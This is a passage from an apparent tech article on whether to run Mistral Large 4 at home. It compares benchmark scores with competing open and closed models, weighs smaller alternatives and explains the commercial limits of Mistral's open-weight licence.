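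CodeReport Global recommends testing prompts and tools through the API before reserving a large GPU server. This is also good advice for home users, who can spend a few dollars on the API to find out whether the full model is good enough for the job. If it isn't, a compressed copy won't be either.

### What the hardware buys

Large 4 scores 26 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of agent work, coding, science and factual knowledge. Maier notes that this puts it tenth of the 23 models compared. The table gives scores from around the release on 29 October. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the open models' coding scores come from Mistral's release post.

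| Model | Intelligence Index v5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | – | 46% |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 40% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | 31% | 19.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 41% | 19.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | – | – |

Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept an agent's changes. Large 4 is clearly better at coding than its overall score suggests, but its leads over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench and DeepSeek on FrontierCode are too small to matter. They may also have been short-lived, as KIberblick reports that Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 4 November.

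Large 4 scores 48% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, about the same as GLM-5.3, but uses 47% fewer tokens per task. On a slow home machine, this matters more than a point or two of accuracy. Mistral had human graders compare pairs of answers to coding prompts without knowing which model wrote them. The graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%.

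Medium reasoning effort is probably better for most home use. Artificial Analysis gives it 23 points instead of 26, but an average task takes 14.8 minutes instead of 20.

All these scores are for the full model, and Unsloth's guide gives none for the compressed files. The 378 GB file may score nearly as well, but the smallest is more likely to fall short, especially on the long command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

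### Smaller models that may do as well

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the strongest argument against buying a machine for Large 4. It scores six points higher on the same version of the index with about half as many parameters, excluding its lookup table. Large 4 takes 378 GB at 2.9 bits per weight. DeepSeek's model would fit in the same space at almost 5.5 bits, where compression reduces quality very little. It is also cheaper through an API, at $0.60 per index task according to KIberblick. Large 4 is ten percentage points ahead on Terminal-Bench, so it may still be worth the extra memory for someone who mainly wants a command-line agent.

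Mistral's smaller models are much weaker than Large 4, so they are poor substitutes for a buyer who insists on a European model. Small 4 needs only about 66 GB in NVFP4 and costs $0.04 per index task, but it scores 4 on the index.

Comparisons with the smallest models are harder because their published scores often come from different versions of the tests. Unsloth lists a score of 21.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 for Qwen4 35B-A3B, which needs about 18 GB at 3 bits. Large 4 scored 41% on version 4.0, so the two scores don't establish that it is twice as good.

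Scores from different versions of the index also can't be compared directly. In August, Willison reported a score of 52 for Qwen 3.8 27B, twice Large 4's current 26, but on an older version. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, gives the Large 4 preview 38 points, while Artificial Analysis now lists the same preview at 25. The change of version alone lowered its score by 13 points. It isn't clear whether the 52 and the 38 come from the same version. Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a single gaming card at 4 bits, so it's easy to test on real work before spending $15,000 on a machine for Large 4.

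### The licence

Mistral publishes the weights under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the MIT licence. According to KIberblick, Mistral's licence allows anyone to use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not. Anyone who passes on the weights has to include the licence notice.

Under the second paragraph of the licence, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers services in which third parties reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have substantial control over its inputs, its parameters or the training data. It excludes products that build the model into specific functions, and services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs. Because of this restriction, Maier calls Large 4 "open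 weights" rather than open source in the strict sense.

An ordinary firm can run Large 4 for its own staff, for example as a coding assistant or to search documents, without asking Mistral. It can also sell software that uses the model for a fixed task, such as summarising contracts. It is less clear whether it can sell a product in which customers can type whatever they like, because the licence doesn't define how much control customers may have over the inputs. KIberblick advises anyone building such a product to ask Mistral first. Renting GPUs to run a private copy should be fine, since the firm isn't offering the model to anyone else.

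A university can use the model for research, change it and publish the changed weights with the notice. It can probably also give its own staff and students access. A computing centre that charges other institutions for access looks much more like a hosting business, and should get Mistral's agreement first.

A hosting company of any size needs a separate licence. The wording of Large 4's licence suggests that a company that sells access to other models may need Mistral's permission even to use Large 4 commercially in its own products.

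Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), used for an earlier model, instead gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A large carmaker would have needed a separate agreement for that model but can run Large 4 without one, while a small hosting start-up would need one only for Large 4.
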